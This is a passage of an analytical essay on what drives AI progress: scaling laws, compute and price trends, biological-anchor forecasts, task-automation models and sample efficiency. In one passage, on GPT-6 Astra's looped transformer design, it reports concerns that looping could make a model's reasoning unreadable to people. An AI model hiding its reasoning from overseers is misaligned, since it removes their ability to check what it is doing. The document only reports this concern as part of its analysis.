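Increasing computation tenfold removes 19% of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's. Because this difference compounds, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM more than doubles with each tenfold increase in its computation. Most of the post-2017 improvements to the transformer, by contrast, help about as much in a small run as in a large one. A transformer without them had a scaling exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

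Switching from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales, because models that followed Kaplan's advice became more unbalanced as compute grew. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, restoring the balance gives a gain of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they use for 2023.

They calculated this with the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants would give about 2.4 instead of 3.7. This would hardly affect the overall result, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a well-balanced transformer against the LSTM and used the formula only to divide the credit between the new design and the better balance.

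### How two changes make up 88% of the gain

Extending all these curves to 2023 gives a 3,360-fold total gain. Because the separate gains multiply, each change's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain | Powers of ten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (with Kaplan's balance) | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
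| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows have a combined gain of about 1,300, which is 3.12 of the total 3.53 powers of ten, or 88%. So two changes, both of which became more valuable as computation grew, account for most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The estimate from the historical record is still 6.5 times larger than their total of 3,360. Better data, which they left out, may account for some of the difference.

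The calculation relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest language models of 2023, and its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The researchers extended the curves to about 65,000 times as much computation. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485 to about 36,000. The two main changes would still provide most of it, so the estimated 88% share is less uncertain than the estimated total of 3,360.

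The measured curve for LSTMs may also understate how well they can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, but few tried to do the same for LSTMs, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training rule, was much worse for transformers than the newer Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that almost removed the difference.

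The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost more to run.

### Why ideas and computation need each other

If these results are roughly right, the share of progress that comes from ideas depends on the scale of training. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law predicts over ten years. At the scale of 2023, the gain from the same ideas was in the thousands. The transformer and larger computing budgets each made the other more valuable. Sutton's essay praises methods that, like the transformer, become more useful as computation increases.

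The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year. Compared with an LSTM of the same performance, its efficiency rises by 63% a year, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, its efficiency advantage stays at a factor of two, so it shows no progress. The first comparison shows progress even though the company has had no new ideas since the first year.

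*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that computation dominates at the frontier, where training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold while improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for about 81% of the combined growth. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability. Ideas that a company keeps to itself can therefore greatly reduce its costs, even if they add little to the field's overall progress.

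Some evidence suggests that ideas can produce large gains without extra computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits better algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of this fall came from replacing LSTMs. However, many people have worked hard on this one target, and faster chips also shorten training time, so the reduction in arithmetic operations could be much smaller.

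Discovering an idea can also take far less computation than benefiting from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 ideas used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have come from experiments that used no more computation than training GPT-2 did. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips.

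Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Those tests matter because an idea that works best at scale may look unpromising in a small trial. Mixture-of-Recursions, for example, is a 2025 design that lets some tokens pass through the same layers several times. It did worse than a standard transformer in the smallest models tested but matched and often beat it in larger ones. A laboratory with only enough computation for the small test would probably have abandoned it.

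Cunningham and colleagues accept that the benefits of past ideas depended on scale. Economists usually model AI capability as *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. On that model, a hundredfold better algorithm is as good as a hundred times more chips. They consider Gundlach's results conclusive evidence against it, and they offer an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

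If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until *T* grows. Under this formula, a brilliant idea would not raise capability until there were enough chips, and a halt in chip production would eventually halt progress from ideas too.

But they also offer another explanation for the same history. Researchers may have found ideas that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If computation stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, the history is better evidence of which ideas people looked for than of which ideas exist. Both explanations fit Gundlach's data, and only a long period of scarce computation would clearly distinguish between them.

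### Faster AI research without broader ability

AI systems now help find new algorithms, so they might supply the ideas themselves. Better algorithms would make better AI, which would find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computation. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

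The researchers put the actual productivity gain at no more than about 9% per point of model improvement. Staff at Anthropic had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when the effect was close to zero. A 9% gain per point compounds to a factor of four over 16 points. The researchers think the fourfold claim is probably too high, but also that each extra point has recently become more valuable. Their September 2026 estimate therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

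Even a strong loop might not produce machines that can do most jobs, because the loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capability that makes AI useful for finding algorithms from the broad capability that makes it useful in the rest of the economy. If broad capability depends more on data that better algorithms cannot supply, it could rise slowly while narrow capability rises very quickly. They expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics.

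The loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose training has two stages of 50 days each and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that stage 100 times faster cuts the total from 100 days to 50.5, and further improvements to it can save at most another half day. AI agents also reached a limit in an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, when they tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress had almost stopped after they spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but the returns to their work diminished much more slowly.

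Patel's forecast that AI researchers will soon build broadly capable AI depends on narrow progress leading to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen. A system that is good only at improving benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, or to keep updating its parameters during use, and then its successors could learn jobs as people do. They do not estimate how likely this is. Without such a discovery, faster research would still help the approach Douglas and Bricken described, by making it cheaper to train a model on each task. But somebody would still have to collect the data on each job.

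### Whether a new architecture is needed

Several prominent researchers think that present methods lack something that more computation will not supply, but they disagree about what it is.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the models learn to predict the wrong things. An LLM predicts the next token, and many video models predict individual pixels, which means attending to much irrelevant detail. LeCun's design, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), first converts what it observes into a more abstract description, then makes predictions about that description. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and use the predictions to plan. According to the publication Transformer, a robot using a version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen, although such systems still manage only fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised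 more than $1 billion.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, objects to relying on human data. At his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, he hopes to repeat AlphaZero's success far more widely with systems that learn only from their own experience. Rogers's objection to comparisons with games applies here too. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company in January 2026, also wants models that keep learning from experience instead of staying fixed after training.

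Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers", because the scale is already so large. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that models generalise much worse than people, and that making them a hundred times larger would improve them but not transform them.

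Many academics had similar doubts. In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the mathematical results and the large capability gains of 2026, and some might now answer differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Otherwise, he thinks existing techniques "with some innovation" might be enough.

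People who expect current methods to be enough point out that scaling still works and that the alternatives are far behind. Oliver Cameron, whose start-up Odyssey builds models that simulate the world, compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. These models need far more data to improve, and the most useful kind, first-person video of everyday tasks, is much scarcer than text. So LLMs could reach the goal first even if another design would be better in the long run. Still, the companies are hedging. OpenAI, for example, has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

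It is hard to show that a new approach can do something LLMs cannot. Yuan Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, combines an LLM with explicit concepts that the system can manipulate. The company reports that when an engineer asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet, its platform proposed a lattice with scales like a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither was an expert. Scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades, so both systems may have drawn on the same work.

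Most of these researchers are talking about AGI, superintelligence or human-level intelligence, which is a different goal from automating office work. Even if LeCun is right that LLMs will never understand the world as people do, a company might still train one to process every invoice it receives. Sutskever's doubts about generalisation and Tworek's about learning after training bear most directly on replacing workers, because both affect whether a model can still do a job when the job changes.

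### What changed inside the models of 2026

The leading companies publish little about their designs, and what is known about the most discussed change of 2026 comes partly from a leak. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*). The newsletter Latent Space called Astra "lightly looped" but gave no details or evidence.

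An ordinary transformer passes each token through a series of layers once. A looped one sends it through some of those layers again before producing output. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers that passes each token through all of them twice. This takes as much computation as running a model with 44 layers, but it saves memory because the model stores only half as many layer weights.

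Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is the most reliable public fact about the design. It limits how much looping Astra could use, but it would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some looping but owes most of its improvement to better training recipes and data.

Kahn reports that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation. *SMELT* (2026), a more careful comparison by a team from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, found a much smaller saving. The team points out that many earlier studies compared models with the same number of stored parameters and let the looped model do more computation. They instead compared models with almost the same computation per token, total number of parameters, and memory for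 keeping track of earlier text. They sent tokens through the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added more experts to restore the number of parameters.

In models of up to 54 billion parameters, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach the same loss by 6.8% to 18%. The reduction grew with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, and the benefit was largest for computer code. An 18% reduction is a compute-equivalent gain of 1 / 0.82, or about 1.22. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, about six weeks of growth gives developers the same benefit.

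## Forecasts built on compute growth

Premise 3 is that computation is growing fast enough, at bearable cost, to reach the human standard on most work tasks. Six weeks of this growth can match a good design change, but only while the growth continues and somebody pays for it. Researchers have good figures for the growth, but the cost figures are contested. Nobody knows how much computation the human standard requires, so forecasters have estimated it from the human brain or built economic models around different guesses.

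### How fast computation is growing

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. The figure for total capacity comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
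| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |

Each year, developers spend about 3.5 times as much on training as the year before, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance. Together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from bigger budgets and a quarter from better chips. At the present rate, training compute rises tenfold in about 17 months. If budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving, the same increase would take nearly six years.

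Chip performance per dollar does not improve steadily either. Epoch AI found that it rose by 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are based on peak speeds from specification sheets, and real workloads run slower.

The training figures are estimates too. According to Our World in Data, GPT-6 Astra has the highest known total, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest, have no figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* says that estimates in the most confident category could be wrong by a factor of three, and speculative ones by a factor of 31. Errors of this size matter little to a trend that covers a 10,000-fold increase, but they make it hard to tell whether growth has slowed in the past year.

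### What a given result costs

Training compute affects how good a model can be, but an employer pays for inference. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Across the benchmarks, the price of a fixed score fell about 13-fold a year. It fell fastest, 75-fold a year, when a model had first reached the score, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

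*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found much slower declines in the posted prices of 3,208 models from 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' greater token use outweighed the lower price per token.

The choice of measure greatly affects estimates of when machines could replace workers. Suppose a machine can do a task today but costs 100 times as much as the worker. The table shows how long the machine's cost would take to fall to the worker's if each rate continued.

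| Measure | Fall in price per year | Years to match the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold | 1.8 |
| The same, for a score first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 3.0 |
| Posted prices adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 6.3 |
| Price per completed task | None | Never |

The measures conflict less than they seem to. Roodman and Bye switch to the cheapest adequate model at every date, as a firm might if it only needed its invoices checked as well as they were last year. A firm that always buys the newest reasoning model gets better work but may not pay less. Both measures of quality also depend on benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. We should therefore treat the 13-fold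 figure as the rate for exam-like tasks that models can already do, and expect prices to fall more slowly for messier work.

### Power, chips and capital

Electricity supply is one limit on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the data centres OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt is enough for roughly a million American homes. If this capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, nearly as much as the whole United States now uses on average. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, to somewhere above ten gigawatts in 2027.

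The largest single sites still leave some room for larger training runs. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate the site could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in 18 days. A run ten times larger would take six months, and one a hundred times larger would take five years. Developers can combine several sites, but the next hundredfold increase will require much more construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 14 months after Colossus 2 reached its current size. That would be a 2.5-fold increase, whereas training compute growing fivefold a year would rise 6.5-fold in the same period.

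Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies fast memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, as the main constraints on chip production in 2025. Factories could have made more of the processors themselves. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Capital is likely to be the tightest limit by the end of the decade. Companies are investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centres, almost 1% of gross world product. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing power, but together they had 15–20% of all operational computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies with a combined 20% share that quadruple their computation each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80%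 within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry.

To keep compute growing fourfold a year from that point, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even with better chips. Three doublings from $1 trillion would take annual investment to about 8% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has greatly accelerated economic growth by then. If spending levelled off, compute would still grow, because the industry would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. Financing does not seem to be the immediate obstacle. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

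If models could do most office work, there would probably be enough chips to run them on a large scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a leading model at once. Running around the clock, those copies would provide as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, about 160 million people are employed in the United States. The harder part of premise 3 is whether the computation available for training will produce a model good enough to do the work.

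### How biological anchors work

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the most influential attempt to estimate how much training transformative AI would take, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method has three steps.

The first step is to estimate how much computation it would take to train a generally intelligent machine, using the human brain as a proof of concept. Something "trained" the brain to be generally intelligent, so a similar amount might train a machine. Epoch AI explains that this amount has no single obvious interpretation, so Cotra used six, called biological anchors.

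The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while growing up, which Cotra counts as the first 32 years. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

The evolution anchor instead counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons, on the assumption that evolution served as the training process. Most of those nervous systems belonged to tiny worms. At about 10²⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or roughly 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor.

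Three neural-network anchors lie between these extremes. They start with a network that performs about as many operations a second as the brain, then use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it needs:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The length of an example depends on how long the model must act before it can learn whether it did well, which might be a second for predicting a word or years for running a company. Increasing the length from a second to an hour multiplies the total compute by 3,600, and increasing it to a year multiplies the total by about 30 million. Cotra made estimates for short, medium and long examples. The sixth anchor bases the network's size on the amount of information in the human genome. According to Cold Takes, a blog that summarised the report, the neural-network anchors account for most of the result.

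The second step is to project effective compute by multiplying three trends: how much developers will spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how far improved algorithms reduce the computation needed. The third is to find the year in which the projected amount reaches the requirement. Because the anchors give a wide range of requirements, the result is a probability for each year. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra revised the median to about 2040.

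Biological anchors compare machines with the brain by the amount of computation. On this approach, a machine needs enough computation and a general training method that can use it, but not neurons, a childhood or a human way of thinking. This makes biological anchors a numerical version of the case for brute force. Because the method compares only quantity, it doesn't address what might go wrong if a machine has as much computation as a brain but learns less from it.

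The lifetime anchor has already had a similar test. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the computation of a human upbringing, and GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times as much as an upbringing. If one upbringing's worth of computation were enough for current methods, GPT-4 would have been as adaptable as an educated adult. Cotra expected neural networks to learn less efficiently than people and gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

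### Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, attacked forecasts of this kind in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue with imaginary versions of other forecasters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that brains and computers use resources so differently that a quantity measured in one is no guide to the other. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted AGI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The same problem applies to counting operations if the machine has a different design from the brain, even though operations seem a more sensible measure than watts.

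Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find better designs well before current methods reached Cotra's anchors. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky thought Moravec's forecast failed because Moravec considered only the computation needed to run a mind and ignored the much larger amount needed to train one. Evolution trained the brain almost by blind chance, while a child learns a great deal from each experience. Yudkowsky expected new designs to make AI training less like evolution and more like a child's learning, which would reduce the computation required by an unknown factor.

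Defenders of the anchors reply that the anchors were meant to set an upper bound on the date, not to pinpoint it. If brute force would be enough by the 2050s, a better idea can only bring the date forward. This defence is fair if the higher anchors are enough, which depends on current methods having no gap that more training would fail to close.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted the general approach but thought most of the report's detail made little difference. The blogger argued that if Moore's law continues long enough, computers will meet any requirement, however absurd, so the forecast mainly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the forecast depended on the trend in algorithms, which Cotra admitted to having studied least and estimated mainly from one paper about image recognition.

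### Alexander's 2026 review

Six years of data now allow a partial check of Cotra's forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Alexander used John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the later estimate was 10.7-fold.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3-fold each year, and the later estimate was 3.0-fold. Cotra's main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered that figure because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow benchmark, and nobody could do the same for a transformative model that did not yet exist.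 Alexander thinks Cotra should have raised the figure instead, because researchers had already found the easy improvements to AlexNet, while many remained for the largest language models.

The table shows how many years compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at each rate. That is roughly the gap Alexander has in mind between the AI of 2020 and the middle of Cotra's range. Each number of years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

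| Assumption | Physical compute | Algorithms | Combined growth per year | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 12 |

Cotra's total and the later estimate for physical compute alone are both 3.6 by coincidence. Correcting the figure for algorithms accounts for nine of the ten years saved, which supports nostalgebraist's point that one or two parameters determine the answer. The calculation holds each rate constant, but growth slows in Cotra's full model, which is one reason its median came later than 22 years.

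Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. If Cotra's compute requirement is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date moves by 5.4 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but only 2.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that using only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast. When Crox put the later numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

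A published reply argues that Alexander is too generous. Averaging several estimates can cancel out random errors, but not the errors of a method that produces bad estimates. In the reply's view, an anchor made up mostly of worms was a warning that the method had become disconnected from its subject, even though an equally poor anchor at the other end balanced it. The reply also disputes Alexander's statement that no new paradigm has appeared. GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, compared with the usual hundredfold increase between generations. Much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer, which the reply considers the sort of change Yudkowsky had predicted.

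The reply is right that longer thinking affected progress in a way Cotra's model did not include. After reasoning models arrived, record scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise more than twice as fast, though the growth of training compute did not speed up to match. But Yudkowsky expected designs that would make such measurements useless, and reasoning models are still transformers that improve with computation. On this point, the evidence better fits Alexander's conclusion that progress has been smooth and measurable. Neither side can yet claim its date was right, because no system has met Cotra's definition.

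The growth rate is also uncertain. At the slow end of the historical estimate for language models, the computation needed halves every 14 months. At that rate, algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year, and crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes about 15 years instead of 12.

We can use the same method to estimate the effect of a capital shortage. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so GPT-6 Astra used roughly 3,000 times as much. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, they contributed another factor of about 1,000. Together these make up about six and a half of the twelve orders of magnitude, a total that is itself a guess. At 10.7-fold annual growth, the rest would take a little over five years. If training budgets stopped growing now, better chips and algorithms would provide only 4.5-fold annual growth, and the rest would take more than eight years. It could take much longer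 if, as the evidence from larger training runs suggests, better algorithms depend on growing scale.

### Korinek and Suh's model of tasks

Cotra's method gives one threshold for one very capable system. Employers can automate work one task at a time, long before such a system exists, so a forecast of substitution needs a separate threshold for each task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) provides these by ranking all human tasks by the computation a machine needs to do them.

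The model divides work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, planning a lecture, reading students' expressions and many other steps. Korinek and Suh assume that these tasks never change and that new jobs only combine them in new ways. Machines can do every task whose computational demands fall below an automation index *I*, which grows exponentially. People still have to do the tasks above it.

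The outcome depends on how tasks are spread along this scale. If the human brain can perform only so much computation, there may be a hardest task, and the index eventually passes it. Alternatively, there may be a long tail of ever harder tasks that the index never fully covers. In the simplest versions, with the index starting at 1, the automated shares are

Bounded: share = log I / log I_max

Long tail: share = 1 − I^(−λ)

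where *I_max* is the computation for the hardest task and *λ* sets how quickly the tail thins out.

In an example with 100 tasks, the index grows tenfold a year. In the bounded case, the hardest task needs 10²⁰ times as much computation as the easiest, and each tenfold range contains five tasks. In the long-tailed case, each tenfold increase in the index automates 5% of the remaining tasks, so *λ* is about 0.022.

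| Years | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated, bounded | 5 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks automated, long tail | 5 | 23 | 40 | 64 | 87 | 99 |

After five years the two cases differ by only two tasks, which is too little to detect in any real survey of work. After 20 years, one economy has no tasks left that only people can do, while the other still has 36. We therefore cannot infer from a smooth record of automation so far whether full automation is coming. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek calls the distribution of task complexity the "key differentiator" between the scenarios.

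The model also shows that wages can collapse while some tasks still need people. Automation at first raises wages, because machines do more of the work and the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. If *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, people stop being scarce once the automated share reaches

K / (K + L)

This happens at 50% with equal amounts of capital and labour, and at 91% with ten times as much capital as labour. In one example of the second case, total wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% by the time the share reaches 91%. Beyond that point, some people do the same tasks as machines, for the same return.

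Korinek and Suh simulate four futures. In the first, automation is slow and there is a long tail of tasks, so output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. In the second and third, tasks are bounded and full automation arrives in 20 years and five years respectively. Wages collapse before full automation in both, after about three years in the five-year version. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but leaves a long tail. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough capital to make labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and five-year dates from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton rather than deriving them from the model.

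### Whether computation measures difficulty

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation they require because human effort is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, but it may take a brain the equivalent of billions. Seeing feels effortless to us, but it occupies a large part of the brain and takes a machine a lot of computation. Their mathematics would work with any other measure that put tasks in the same fixed order.

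Tasks are hard to rank in a fixed order by the computation they need, because that depends on the method, as the history of Go shows. Korinek and Suh can treat better algorithms as faster growth in the index, but that works only if an idea reduces the computation every task needs by about the same factor, and a better way to evaluate Go positions doesn't reduce the computation needed for bookkeeping.

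The order in which machines master tasks can also look wrong. Patel complains, for example, that GPT-6 can do famous mathematics but not a video editor's job. If difficulty depended only on computation, a machine with enough for the mathematics should have enough for the editing. Korinek and Suh could answer that the editor's job includes some small task, perhaps judging what a particular client will find funny, that needs even more computation than the mathematics. But nobody can measure the computation a task needs before a machine has done it, so this answer would fit any pattern of success and failure.

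The index counts the operations a machine uses to perform a task, whereas Cotra's anchors count the much larger number used in training. Neither accounts for information the machine never received, such as what a bookkeeper knows about particular clients, and a larger data centre would not supply it. A firm would have to keep recording that information as the clients changed, or buy a machine that could learn about them as quickly as the bookkeeper does.

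## Learning new tasks from little experience

A bookkeeper learns from a few months of invoices which clients pay late. According to Premise 4, a machine could do such work without learning the way the bookkeeper does, because training on many tasks in advance would cover the new ones too. Developers might train a model on nearly everything the work involves. Or broad training might enable a model to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, even if that training took far more data than any person ever sees.

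### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill over a range of tasks. Leaving out the averaging over tasks and over possible courses of training, the definition says that

intelligence ∝ skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system starts with, such as built-in knowledge of objects or counting. Experience is the data and practice it then gets. Generalisation difficulty measures how much the test cases differ from anything the system has met. If two machines reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs only a thousandth of the knowledge and practice the other does, it is a thousand times as intelligent by this measure.

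Chollet argues that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by writing in more knowledge or adding training examples until the system faces few unfamiliar situations. With unlimited priors or experience, a system can show high skill "at any number of tasks" and still barely generalise.

An employer might be content with a machine that performs the tasks it was trained for, even if it can't learn new ones from little experience. This limitation is an obstacle to replacing workers only if the work keeps producing tasks that nobody prepared the machine for, or if preparing it costs too much.

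### How much text people and models see

Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report of a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million by college age. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates about 200 million by adulthood, assuming 2,000 words an hour. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, roughly 90,000 to 160,000 times the number of words an adult has encountered.

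The comparison leaves out everything people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including this would raise a person's total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, but argues that people born blind or deaf miss much of it and are no less intelligent. Still, the setting in which children hear words probably helps them learn. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what children aged 6 to 36 months heard at home, which don't show what "it" refers to in a sentence like "put it there". With more text, the models improved acceptably at grammar but improved less at meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

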